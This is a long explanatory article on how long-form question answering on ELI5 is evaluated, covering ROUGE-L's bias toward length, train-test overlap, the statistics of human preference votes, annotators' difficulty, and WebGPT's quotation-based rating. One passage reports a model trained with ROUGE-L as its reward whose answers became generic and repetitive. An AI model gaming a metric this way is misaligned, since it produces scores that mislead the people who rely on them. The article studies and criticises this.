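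Longer answers tend to score higher, and the formula shows why. For an answer of $n$ words and a reference of $m$ words with a common subsequence of length $L$, the score is $F = 2L/(m+n)$. Adding $\Delta n$ words that lengthen the common subsequence by $\Delta L$ raises the score whenever

$$\frac{\Delta L}{\Delta n} > \frac{L}{m+n} = \frac{F}{2}$$

At a score of 24.4, or $F = 0.244$, the right-hand side is 0.122. Extra text therefore raises the score as long as about one added word in eight extends the match, even if that word is "the". For an answer with a lower score, an even smaller fraction of the added words has to match.

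Krishna and colleagues tested this by cutting every answer from their system to its first 10%, 20% and so on, and scoring what was left. They then repeated each fragment until it was as long as the original, to separate the effects of length and content.

| Share of answer kept | Average length in tokens | ROUGE-L, cut | ROUGE-L, cut and repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
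| 30% | 56 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 50% | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 80% | 149 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| 100% | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

The score rises as more of the answer is included, but most of it comes early. The first 37 tokens, a sentence or two, earn 85% of the full score, and the last fifth of the answer adds 0.2. Even the first 18 tokens score higher than RAG's complete answers. An 18-word fragment would need about 13 matching words to score 17.4 against a 130-word reference, so these fragments probably get their scores from the shorter of the dozen references. Repeating a fragment adds at most 0.8, and Krishna and colleagues concluded that length helps but repetition alone is not enough.

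They suspected that length was a large part of their lead over BART-based systems, because they had pretrained their model on whole books while BART was trained to fill gaps in short texts. Answers from Yacine Jernite's public BART demonstration averaged 59 words, while theirs averaged 187. Consistent with this, their system scored below RAG and BART + DPR on a dialogue dataset with one-sentence replies. But the truncation results suggest that length mattered less than they suspected. When its answers are cut to 56 tokens, the 2021 system still scores 22.2, which is 3.7 points above BART + DPR. If BART + DPR's answers were about as long as those in the demonstration, length accounts for about 2 of the 6 points between the two systems, and the rest perhaps comes from the style and the echoed question.

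Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained models directly on the score, using reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward on a mixture of ELI5 and two other sets of long answers. The reward of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by 0.05 during training, which is 5 points on the scale used here. Li and colleagues call this minimal, but on ELI5 it would be half the distance between a random answer and the best human pair. The model's answers became generic, and the share of repeated two-word sequences rose from 4.7% to 8.6%. With GPT-4 as judge, the average rating of its ELI5 answers fell from 3.90 to 3.66 out of 5, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 3.61 to 2.66. But when four of the researchers rated a small sample by hand, the larger model scored slightly higher on ELI5 than its untrained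 version (3.40 against 3.31), so it is doubtful that training harmed its answers as it clearly did the smaller model's.

### Splitting the data again

Krishna and colleagues suggested searching for paraphrased questions automatically, then having people confirm and remove the repeats. As an alternative, they suggested holding out whole subjects, for example by keeping every question about sports out of the training set. Either way, they advised redividing the full pool of questions instead of deleting repeats from the existing validation set. They estimated that 81% of that set's 1,507 questions were repeats, so deleting them would leave fewer than 300.

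Others took up both ideas within the year. Mahapatra and colleagues examined a draft of a new ELI5 by the original team, who had used a similarity threshold to remove most paraphrases. Similarity scores between its held-out and training questions were 13% lower than in the original. Mahapatra and colleagues concluded that the new version largely solves the problem, but a lower average doesn't show how many paraphrases remain. In October, the Hugging Face user vblagoje (2021) posted a split in *lfqa* with 217,550 training, 3,175 validation and 10,002 test questions, after earlier versions with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.84. This may be the same draft or a related one. Its validation set is about a third the size of the old one, which had 9,812 questions.

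Three students at Georgetown University followed the other proposal. Their dataset, described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5-Category*, has about 105,000 questions from 2017 to 2021, sorted by the subreddit's topic tags. Culture questions form the validation set, Engineering questions form the test set, and nine other categories make up the training set. A second validation set holds 2,375 questions tagged "Repost", meaning they had been asked before. A model that had learned to find and explain information should do about equally well on both validation sets, while one that relied on memory should do better on the reposts.

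The tags separate subjects only loosely. The card's example of an Engineering question asks why old video games still slow down on new hardware, which would fit equally well under Technology, a training category with 14,034 questions. Another 19,312 training questions are tagged "Other". Holding out a subject also changes what the test measures, because a model that reads documents well can still do badly on Engineering if it doesn't know the subject.

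*Cite Pretrain* (2025), which trains models to attribute their answers to sources, took its test questions from an earlier benchmark and its training and development questions from a newer version of ELI5. To reduce overlap, it removed duplicates of the test questions from the training and development sets. Its dataset appendix doesn't define what counts as a duplicate, so paraphrased test questions may have remained.

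Li and colleagues sampled 10,444 ELI5 questions for training and 1,056 for testing, and do not describe checking for repeats between the two sets. The overlap was probably small because the training sample was small. Krishna and colleagues found an average of 2.8 paraphrases of each validation question among 272,634 training questions, and a random sample of 10,444 would include about 4% of them. Roughly one test question in ten would then have a paraphrase in the training sample, or somewhat more, since the original search stopped at seven per question. Any repeats did not visibly help the models. Those trained to imitate the reference answers directly got the lowest ELI5 ratings of any 3-billion-parameter model in the study, 2.19 from GPT-4 against 3.90 for the untrained version. Li and colleagues blamed the casual and sometimes wrong Reddit answers.

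Much recent work avoids the issue because it does not train models on ELI5. *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* uses at most 1,000 of its questions, only for testing, though the underlying language models may have been pretrained on the same Reddit threads. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) is a benchmark that uses ELI5 answers as samples of human writing, so the questions hardly matter. The researchers had a language model answer 15,000 of the questions and tested whether detectors could tell its answers from Reddit users' answers.

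## What the human comparisons showed

ROUGE-L barely separates good answers from bad ones, so the nearly equal scores with relevant and random documents did not show whether a reader would notice a difference. Krishna and colleagues therefore asked people to compare the answers. The votes split almost evenly between the two kinds of answers, and Krishna and colleagues took this as confirmation that the documents made no difference. They published every vote count but no significance tests or margins of error, which matter a lot when judging whether an even split means there was no difference.

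### How the comparisons worked

Twenty people volunteered as judges, most of them English-speaking graduate students in computer science. For each pair, a volunteer saw a question and two answers in random order, and chose:

1. which answer answered the question better, or was more relevant to it
2. which was more coherent, or had less repetition
3. which was more factually correct

Volunteers could choose "tie" if they couldn't decide. They could also use a search engine, though Krishna and colleagues suggested sticking to Wikipedia. Some volunteers had little time, so the instructions gave priority to relevance, and far fewer people voted on coherence and correctness.

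The volunteers saw the answers but not the documents behind them, so their votes can show whether relevant documents made the answers better, but not whether the generator used those documents. The volunteers also saw less of each question than the Reddit users who wrote the reference answers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), who later reused these votes in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, noted that the questions consisted of the post's title alone, 17 words on average.

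### The votes

The five comparisons received 1,007 votes on relevance in total, about 50 per volunteer. In the table, "relevant" and "random" refer to the documents the system had when it wrote the answer, and $p$ is the sampling setting. The last column gives A's share of the votes, excluding ties, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true preferences that fit the votes).

| Answer A | Answer B | Prefer A | Prefer B | Tie | A's share of decided votes |
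|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, $p=0.6$ | Random, $p=0.6$ | 78 | 64 | 51 | 55% (47–63%) |
| Relevant, $p=0.9$ | Random, $p=0.9$ | 52 | 63 | 54 | 45% (36–54%) |
| Relevant, $p=0.6$ | Reference answer | 29 | 138 | 36 | 17% (12–24%) |
| Relevant, $p=0.9$ | Reference answer | 49 | 203 | 31 | 19% (15–25%) |
| Relevant, $p=0.6$ | Relevant, $p=0.9$ | 65 | 48 | 46 | 58% (48–66%) |

The votes on coherence and correctness are below, in the order "prefer A, prefer B, tie".

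| Answer A | Answer B | More coherent | More factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, $p=0.6$ | Random, $p=0.6$ | 12, 6, 4 | 10, 2, 9 |
| Relevant, $p=0.9$ | Random, $p=0.9$ | 26, 30, 26 | 23, 29, 30 |
| Relevant, $p=0.6$ | Reference answer | 8, 77, 23 | 2, 65, 19 |
| Relevant, $p=0.9$ | Reference answer | 14, 65, 27 | 6, 78, 24 |
| Relevant, $p=0.6$ | Relevant, $p=0.9$ | 42, 79, 37 | 47, 58, 52 |

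Krishna and colleagues highlighted differences of more than 10 percentage points that rested on more than 50 votes, and did not test for significance. This rule is lenient. They reported that answers at $p=0.6$ were more relevant than answers at $p=0.9$ based on a 65 to 48 vote, a difference of 10.7 points, but two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Their finding that the answers at $p=0.9$ were more coherent is much safer, because a 79 to 42 split would almost never happen by chance.

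### How much an even split can rule out

At $p=0.6$, 78 of the 142 decided votes (55%) favored relevant documents. If readers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than a quarter of the time. But the confidence interval runs from 47% to 63%, so the votes are also compatible with a clear advantage for relevant documents. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a non-significant result is commonly misread as showing no difference, when the sample may have been too small to detect one.

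Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) give the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people would give a significant result more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time. They also surveyed human evaluations in language research and found that most had too few items or raters to detect small differences.

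Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of decided votes that a pairwise comparison needs. If the true preference is $\frac{1}{2}+\delta$, so that $\delta$ is 0.05 for a 55 to 45 split, then

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, $1-\beta$ is the power, and $z_q$ is the value below which a share $q$ of a standard normal distribution falls. With the usual 5% risk and 80% power, the formula simplifies to about $1.96/\delta^2$. A 65 to 35 preference then takes about 87 votes, a 60 to 40 preference about 196, and a 55 to 45 preference about 780. (Lee's own rule of thumb uses 90% power, which raises the last number to about 1,050.)

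By the same formula, 142 decided votes can reliably detect only a split of at least about 62 to 38. If relevant documents really won 55% of the time, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five. A significant result would also exaggerate the advantage, because it would require at least 84 of the 142 votes, or 59%. Collecting 780 decided votes at the same rate of ties would have taken about 1,060 judgments, more than the volunteers made in all five comparisons.

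Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from an experiment's observed result. The 55 to 45 split used here represents a modest advantage that a researcher would want to know about, and it matches the observed split only by coincidence.

The comparison at $p=0.9$ had the opposite result. Together, the two comparisons had 130 votes for relevant documents and 127 for random ones. Pooling them assumes that any benefit from relevant documents is about the same in both settings. The gap between 55% and 45% is small enough to be chance. Under that assumption, the share preferring relevant documents lies between about 45% and 57%.

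The pooled votes also allow an equivalence test, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends for showing that a difference is too small to matter. If the smallest difference that matters is a 60 to 40 preference in either direction, the pooled votes pass, because the test's 90% interval runs from about 45% to 56%. They would fail with a limit of 55 to 45. The human comparison is therefore evidence against a large or moderate advantage for either side, which is a stronger conclusion than "no significant difference", but it doesn't rule out a small advantage.

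### Ties and repeated judges

The percentages above leave out ties, which made up 26% of the votes at $p=0.6$ and 32% at $p=0.9$. Lee also drops ties, reasoning that they give no information about direction, and treats the result as a best case for detecting a difference. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side moves the shares closer to 50%, to 54% and 47%.

The intervals also treat every vote as independent, although the same 20 people cast all of them. Suppose one volunteer likes concrete examples. If one set of answers has more examples, that volunteer's votes will tend to go the same way, and ten of those votes will tell us less than one vote each from ten people. With $m$ decided votes per volunteer and a correlation of $\rho$ between votes by the same person, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. If all 20 took part equally in the comparison at $p=0.6$, each cast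 about seven decided votes. A correlation of 0.1, chosen only as an illustration, would then widen the interval from 47–63% to about 45–65%.

The real correlation is unknown. It is probably small for the comparison of relevant and random documents, because the two sets of answers came from the same generator and were so similar that a volunteer's tastes would have little effect on the votes. It could be larger for the comparisons with reference answers, but those splits are too lopsided for it to matter. Lee found almost no such effect in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, but looked at votes on the same prompt rather than votes by the same person.

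Nobody can settle this from the public data. Xu, Song and colleagues released the 2021 votes, including ties, in *lfqa_eval*, but the fields they list do not include who cast each vote. The intervals also cover only the chance variation from sampling judges like these 20, so they don't show how biologists or ordinary Reddit readers would have voted.

### Equal answers, or judges who could not tell

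With thousands of votes, an even split could still mean either that the answers were equally good (or equally bad) or that one set was better in ways the volunteers couldn't see. Krishna and colleagues put the result under a heading saying that human evaluation "validates our findings", which assumes the answers were equal. But in the same passage they write that people struggled to choose between the two, which fits the other explanation just as well.

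The tie option doesn't help, because it covered both cases. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) later separated them in its human audit. Judges could choose "tie" if both answers were equally good, or "both bad / cannot judge" if both were wrong or they could not reach a reliable verdict. With that form, the 105 ties between relevant and random documents would have been informative. If most had been "cannot judge", the even split would be weak evidence about the answers.

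Across both settings, the volunteers preferred the reference answer in 341 of 419 decided votes (81%), which is evidence that they were not guessing. They also noticed the difference in coherence between $p=0.6$ and $p=0.9$, which is subtler because the same system wrote both answers. So if random documents had made the answers much less coherent or sent them off topic, the volunteers would very likely have noticed.

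It is less clear that the judges would have noticed factual errors. The reference answers won on coherence by 77 to 8 and 65 to 14, and judging coherence takes no knowledge of the subject. They were also unusually long, because Krishna and colleagues used the longest of the roughly dozen answers to each question. By Xu and colleagues' count, these averaged 300 words, against 182 for the system's. Length can't be the main reason they won, because always picking the longer answer matches only 61% of the decided votes, while always picking the human answer matches 81%. But a judge who knew nothing about the subject could still have had other reasons to prefer them.

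The votes on correctness do not settle this objection, although the reference answers won 65 to 2 and 78 to 6, the most lopsided results in the study. A volunteer who has read a rambling, repetitive answer will probably doubt its facts too, and the counts cannot separate that reaction from real fact-checking. Volunteers could also skip the question, so those who answered may have been the ones who felt most sure. The study did not include pairs that differed only in a planted factual error, which would have been a cleaner test.

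In the summary figure, Krishna and colleagues state that random documents do not "measurably impact" the factual correctness of the answers. Roy's 2021 post on Google's research blog, *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering*, repeats the claim. The only direct evidence is 103 votes on correctness, of which 39 were ties, 33 favored relevant documents and 31 favored random ones. The interval for relevant documents' share of the untied votes runs from 40% to 63%. "Measurably" is accurate, but so few votes allow only a very coarse measurement.

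In the smaller sample, at $p=0.6$, the volunteers instead preferred relevant documents on correctness by 10 to 2, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Krishna and colleagues warn against reading much into samples below 50, and they are right here, because relevant and random documents were compared on six questions (three at each setting) and the chance of at least one result this extreme by luck is about one in five. The larger sample, at $p=0.9$, leaned towards random documents, 29 to 23.

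The word counts from the random-document control suggest that the generator took very little from either set of documents, which makes equal quality the more likely explanation. The judges' votes alone show that relevant documents gave no large advantage that a computer science student would notice, and they leave the accuracy of the answers mostly untested.

### Whether the study showed human evaluation to be unreliable

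In their abstract, Krishna and colleagues report that human evaluations used for other text generation tasks are "unreliable" for long-form question answering. In measurement, a method is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, for example when a second judge compares the same pair of answers.

Xu and colleagues note that only one person judged each pair of answers, so an agreement rate can't be calculated from the votes. The study reports a kappa only for labeling paraphrased questions.

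The votes give a rough lower limit on how often judges would agree. Suppose a share $q_i$ of judges would prefer the reference answer in pair $i$. Two judges picked at random then agree on that pair with probability $q_i^2+(1-q_i)^2$. The average of this over all pairs is at least $\bar{q}^2+(1-\bar{q})^2$, where $\bar{q}$ is the average of $q_i$. With $\bar{q}=0.81$, two judges who both had a preference would agree at least 69% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The volunteers' judgments were therefore probably fairly reliable on the comparison with reference answers.

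For relevant against random documents, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 50% on agreement between judges, which is uninformative because it is chance level. The votes could have been coin tosses, or each pair could have had an obvious winner, with each side winning about half of the pairs. A second judge for each pair would have shown which was closer to the truth. If the judges had agreed only at chance level, experts would still have been needed to find out whether the answers were equally good or the volunteers had missed something.

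The study made no comparison with experts either. To support the word "unreliable", it offers interviews in which volunteers described how hard the task was, and an earlier finding that crowdworkers are unlikely to read long texts carefully. The difficulty of the task is a good reason to suspect that the judgments are poor, but it does not show how poor they are. No crowdworkers judged answers in this study, so it did not test the kind of evaluation that the abstract criticizes.

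The body of the paper is milder than the abstract. Krishna and colleagues conclude there that human evaluation is "challenging but necessary", and recommend simpler tasks for the judges. They also rely on their volunteers for two of their main arguments, that random documents did no harm and that ROUGE-L is misleading because it ranks the system above answers that people prefer. Both arguments would be weaker if the votes were as unreliable as the abstract suggests. Roy's March 2021 blog post lists the other three problems with the benchmark but not this one, although a short post may omit things for many reasons.

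None of these omissions was unusual. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey of text generation papers in which only 23% reported statistical analyses of their results and the median human evaluation covered 100 texts. Practice has not improved much. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. None had used a power analysis to choose the sample size, only 46% reported how well the raters agreed, and the median sample was 170. By those standards the 2021 comparisons were fairly large, and Krishna and colleagues published the counts needed to check them. Two years later, Xu and colleagues hired domain experts to judge long answers and measured their agreement, finding kappas between 0.40 and 0.65, depending on the subject.

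## Why the annotators found the answers hard to judge

After the voting, Krishna and colleagues interviewed some of the volunteers, who said they found the task hard mainly because they did not know the subjects and the answers were long.

Most annotators found the questions and answers interesting, but they were computer science students and often didn't know the topics, which included history, politics and biology. Although they could consult Wikipedia, they said that domain experts (people with a degree or work experience in a subject) would be better at judging whether an answer was correct.

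The annotators reported spending two minutes on a pair on average, and many pairs took careful thought. The hardest answers to judge were partly correct but then contradicted or repeated themselves, as the system's answers often did. When one answer came from a Reddit user, both were often fluent and similar in style until one drifted off topic, so an annotator who stopped reading early could miss the main difference.

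Krishna and colleagues do not say how many volunteers they interviewed or what they asked. The two-minute figure is the volunteers' own estimate.

### One answer, sentence by sentence

One sample answer in the study's appendix responds to a question about what fire is and how light and heat can come from something we can't touch. A correct answer would explain that fire is a rapid reaction between a fuel and oxygen. The reaction releases energy, which heats the gases, and most of a wood fire's yellow light comes from glowing particles of soot. The system's answer has 201 words in eleven sentences.

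| | Claim in the answer | Fault | What a judge needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fire is a reaction of fuel (oxygen) with impurities such as ash, soot and oil | Oxygen reacts with the fuel and is not the fuel; burning leaves ash and soot behind | School chemistry |
| 2 | The impurities have a number of causes | It names none of them | Nothing special |
| 3 | A log or candle has the chemical formula "A, C, and G" | No element has the symbol A or G, and wood is a mixture with no single formula | School chemistry |
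| 4 | There is always fuel, and always ash or soot | The first half is true, but burning hydrogen leaves neither ash nor soot | School chemistry |
| 5 | Wood is mostly carbon and hydrogen, and these are the fuels | Dry wood is about 42% oxygen by weight and only 6% hydrogen; the sentence also contradicts sentence 1 | A source for the percentages, nothing special for the contradiction |
| 6 | Hydrogen and oxygen form water and CO2 | CO2 contains carbon, so these two cannot form it alone | School chemistry |
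| 7 | Splitting a log shows combustion as it occurs | Splitting a log does not set it alight | Nothing special |
| 8 | Carbon burns, and an explosion of CO, H2O and H2CO2 gives mostly water and carbon dioxide | The end products are right, but water does not burn, and H2CO2 is formic acid, a minor part of wood smoke | School chemistry for the water, a source for H2CO2 |
| 9 | Smashing logs together is like smashing sand castles | It has nothing to do with fire | Nothing special |
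| 10 | Sand and brick castles collapse at different rates and then start to burn | Sand and brick do not burn | Nothing special |
| 11 | Smoke, ash and flames are the combustion itself | Smoke and ash are products of combustion, and a flame is the glowing gas where it happens | School chemistry |

The answer also never mentions light or heat, which were half of the question. Anyone who goes back to the question can see this.

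A judge who knew no chemistry would probably rate this answer badly because of the sand castles, and would be right to. If the other answer rambled just as much, the judge would have to decide which had the less serious errors, and that depends on sentences like 1 and 6. Even checking a reference book might not be enough. Sentence 5 is wrong by weight, but carbon and hydrogen make up about four-fifths of the atoms in wood, so the judge would still have to decide whether the sentence was about weight or number of atoms.

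Fire is an easy subject, since most computer science students have taken some chemistry. In the same appendix, an answer about shampoo states that the foaming agent is usually hydrogen peroxide. Detergents make the foam and hydrogen peroxide is a bleach, but the sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. Another answer explains why the first second sometimes seems long when you glance at a clock. It correctly names the effect, chronostasis, but wrongly attributes it to the brain being used to seeing the second hand move. The usual explanation is that the brain fills in the time the eyes were moving with the image they land on. A judge who searched for "chronostasis" would find that it is a real term, which might make the rest of the answer more convincing.

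### What fits into two minutes

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At that speed, reading takes up most of the two minutes the volunteers reported.

| Pair | Words | Time to read once | Left from two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers of 130 words, the ELI5 average | 260 | 66 seconds | 54 seconds |
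| Two answers of 190 words, about the system's average | 380 | 96 seconds | 24 seconds |
| One system answer (182 words) and one of the long reference answers (300 words) | 482 | 122 seconds | None |

The fire answer makes about sixteen claims that a judge could check. After reading two answers like it, a judge would have less than a second to check each claim, and looking up the composition of wood would probably use all the remaining time. Two 130-word answers with a dozen claims each would leave a little over two seconds per claim. The pairs in the last row leave no time for checking, so the volunteers must have skimmed some of them or spent longer than average on them.

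These figures are rough. Graduate students may read faster than average, and at 300 words per minute they would have 44 seconds left after reading the second pair. The two-minute average could also combine many quick decisions with a few long ones. Most of the votes were on relevance, and judging relevance doesn't require checking every claim. The shortage of time therefore matters mainly for the votes on correctness. On the other hand, confused text is slow to read. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) found that even English teachers took significantly longer over machine-written stories than over human ones.

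The volunteers' two complaints are connected, because judges who don't know the subject need more time to assess the same answer. A chemist can see at once that sentence 1 has oxygen in the wrong role, but someone else has to look it up.

### Judging by what is visible

Judges who can't check an answer's claims still have to choose, so they may rely on features they can see without knowing the subject, such as fluency, length, structure and specific-sounding detail. The evidence for this comes from other studies. The 2021 interviews do not show that it happened, since Krishna and colleagues report no volunteer who admitted to voting on style and did not collect reasons for individual votes.

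In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers guessed whether a person or a language model had written a text and explained their guess. When the model was OpenAI's GPT-3, they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers labeled the reasons in 150 of the explanations, and 47% of the labels were about form, such as grammar or tone, compared with 25% about content. Telling workers to look for repetition and factual errors, and to be wary of grammar and style as clues, did not significantly improve their guesses. Spotting machine-written text is a different task from judging an answer, but both give raters a reason to look past the style.

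*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were, and compared crowdworkers' error reports with those of experts. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the experts did, and were more likely to miss errors in assertive answers. The fire answer states nearly all of its errors assertively, so annotators could be more likely to miss them.

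In 2019, Fan and colleagues let crowdworkers answer "I don't know", but they did so only about 8% of the time. The questions covered as many subjects as in 2021, so the crowdworkers are unlikely to have known the answer in the other 92% of cases. Their verdicts were not necessarily worthless, since they accepted about the same share of the extractive model's answers as the researchers did with documents at hand. But the totals can be similar even when the two groups disagree about individual answers, and many of the 2019 models' mistakes were obvious. For example, one answer states that jellyfish cannot move and, in the next sentence, that they move.

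### Crowdworkers and long texts

The volunteers reported spending two minutes on each pair. Krishna and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers would read as carefully, and cited an experiment on machine-written stories. In *STORIUM*, Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to rate passages that a model had written to continue a story. The workers were shown the earlier part of the story that the model had used. Their agreement on fluency was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17 for one version of the model and 0.11 for the other. The times between submissions suggested that most workers had not read the earlier part.

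Akoury and colleagues then reran the task, showing annotators only the new passage. Agreement on fluency rose to 0.46 and 0.33, and agreement on coherence rose by less. This is the best evidence that the amount of reading was itself a problem, though the second task was also simpler because it no longer asked whether the passage suited the story.

Shorter texts don't fully solve the problem. Karpinska and colleagues used stories of at most 150 words and asked for four ratings of each. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, barely enough to read 150 words once at Brysbaert's average speed. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of six minutes per story for one worker, but the median gap between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds, enough to read about 50 words. Workers often accept several tasks at once, which inflates the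 recorded time. Stricter entry requirements made no notable difference.

### The simpler tasks that Krishna and colleagues proposed

Krishna and colleagues suggested two ways to make the judges' task simpler.

One approach was to show the judge a single sentence at a time. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) made this into a game. A passage begins with sentences by a human writer and at some point switches to sentences from a language model. The player reveals the sentences one by one, stops at the first that seems machine-written, and explains why. A system scores better if it fools players for more sentences. In a pilot with news articles, about a quarter of the crowdworkers failed a simple attention check. The others found the exact boundary in 15.8% of cases, compared with about 10% for random guessing in a ten-sentence passage.

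This format keeps the reading manageable, and annotators judge only one sentence at a time. But it tests whether text seems human, so a smooth false sentence such as the one about hydrogen peroxide could pass easily. Dugan and colleagues explicitly assume that a system is better when people are worse at detecting its text. That may be reasonable for stories, but it suits explanations poorly, because false explanations are the most important to catch. The follow-up study, *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), collected over 21,000 annotations and still tested whether people could detect generated text.

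The other suggestion was to test systems in real use. Storium is a website where people write stories together, and Akoury and colleagues let its authors request a passage from a model, edit it and publish the result. Their score is the share of the model's text $X$ that survives in the published text $Y$:

$$\mathrm{USER}(X,Y) = \frac{|\mathrm{MATCH}(X,Y)|}{|X|}$$

MATCH counts only unbroken stretches of text that contain at least one word other than common ones like "the", which avoids a weakness of ROUGE-L. Authors kept 15.6% of the text from one version of the model and 9.9% from the other. They kept more when they rated the passage as relevant to their story. Collecting about 175 edited passages per version took three months, and the method works only on that site.

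It would also be hard to transfer to ELI5, because an author knows what the story needs, whereas someone who asks what fire is doesn't know the answer. Real use would show whether people liked an explanation, but they could like a false one. Chatbot Arena, where voters ask the questions themselves, is the closest large-scale version of this idea, and it has the same limitation.

There is little sign that researchers took up either proposal in the first years. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people evaluate the long summaries. Of those, 37 collected a judgment of the whole text, four collected yes-or-no judgments of each sentence, and one tested the summaries in use. The survey doesn't cover answers, and its papers appeared between June 2018 and September 2022, so many came too early to respond to the 2021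 study. Large collections of preferences between long answers, such as *LFQA-HP-1M* in 2026, are still built by having people compare complete answers.

*LongEval* also tested another small task, in which raters marked whether the source document supported each clause of a summary. The summary's score was the share of clauses they accepted. For story summaries, the typical spread between raters on a 100-point scale was 18.5 when they rated whole summaries and 6.8 when they judged clauses. For summaries of biomedical papers, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. A smaller spread doesn't prove that the raters were right, since two people who accepted every clause would agree perfectly. But both methods ranked the systems in the same order, and judging a random half of the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them, which would save time. The method requires a source document,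 which the volunteers in the 2021 study did not have.

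## Giving raters quoted sources to check against

The volunteers in the 2021 study had to judge whether an answer was true from little more than the answer itself. Nine months later, in December 2021, OpenAI published WebGPT, which collected quotations from web pages as it searched. Its raters had the easier task of judging whether those quotations supported the answer. DeepMind's GopherCite, published in March 2022, worked in a similar way. Both teams trained on ELI5 questions, and both used support from quotations as a substitute for truth because people can check it without knowing the subject.

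### How WebGPT's raters worked

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to use a text-only browser. The model can search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages, and the browser saves each quotation with the title and domain of its page. When it stops browsing, the model writes an answer from the question and the saved quotations. To keep the model from finding the original thread, the browser hid Reddit, Quora, and any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

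Contractors first answered about 6,200 questions with the same browser, and the model learned to imitate them. They then made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, 98% of them on ELI5 questions. In outline, the full procedure was:

1. Read the first answer and its quotations, and rate how trustworthy the sources are.
2. Mark each claim in the answer with how well it is supported and how relevant it is.
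3. Do the same for the second answer.
4. Compare the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
5. Give a final verdict on which answer is more useful overall.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable quotation backed it or if it was common knowledge. Contractors did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. For example, a contractor who read that hydrogen peroxide makes shampoo foam (one of the 2021 system's errors) would only have to check whether a quotation supported the claim. If none did, the claim would count against the answer, even if the contractor didn't know what really makes shampoo foam.

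Each comparison still took about ten minutes on average, five times as long as the 2021 volunteers reported, and the whole set took roughly 3,600 hours. Most of the 56 contractors had a degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Two people choosing at random would agree a little over 50% of the time by the same count, so the contractors were slightly less than halfway from chance to full agreement. Nakano and colleagues argue that references make raters more accurate and more consistent. This is plausible, but they did not have the same people judge the same answers with and without references, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

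The comparisons trained a reward model, which reads a question and an answer with its quotations and gives the answer a score $r$. Training fits the scores so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

matches the contractors' verdicts. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues trained on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. To answer a question, their best system wrote 64 answers and returned the one with the highest score. Raters preferred its answers to those of the model that only imitated the contractors 68% of the time.

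This training used only the contractors' overall preferences, so the claim-by-claim checking affected the model only when it changed a preference. For most of the project, contractors could skip all the other steps in 90% of their tasks.

### The 56% and the 69%

Nakano and colleagues compared the best system's answers with two kinds of human answer. They counted each tie as half a vote, which gives the losing side a slightly higher share than leaving ties out. Raters preferred the system's answers to those the contractors wrote using the browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Counted the same way, the 2021 system had won 23% of its comparisons with Reddit answers.

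For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed all citations and quotations from WebGPT's answers. Reddit answers rarely have citations, so raters could otherwise have told at once which answer came from the model. The researchers also worried that their detailed criteria might differ from what ordinary readers want, so they hired new contractors and gave them short instructions. They asked the contractors to judge which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would be more helpful to the person asking, and to look up any claim that wasn't obvious. The raters behind the 69% therefore had no quotations to check against, much like the 2021 volunteers, although quotations had been used in training the system.

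Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56% for several reasons. Both answers came with references, so raters could check facts. The detailed instructions made it clearer what a preference meant. WebGPT and the contractors wrote in a similar style, whereas Reddit answers were easy to recognise even without citations. People on the subreddit want original, simplified explanations, which the raters were not told to reward. Many questions there also get only a few low-effort answers.

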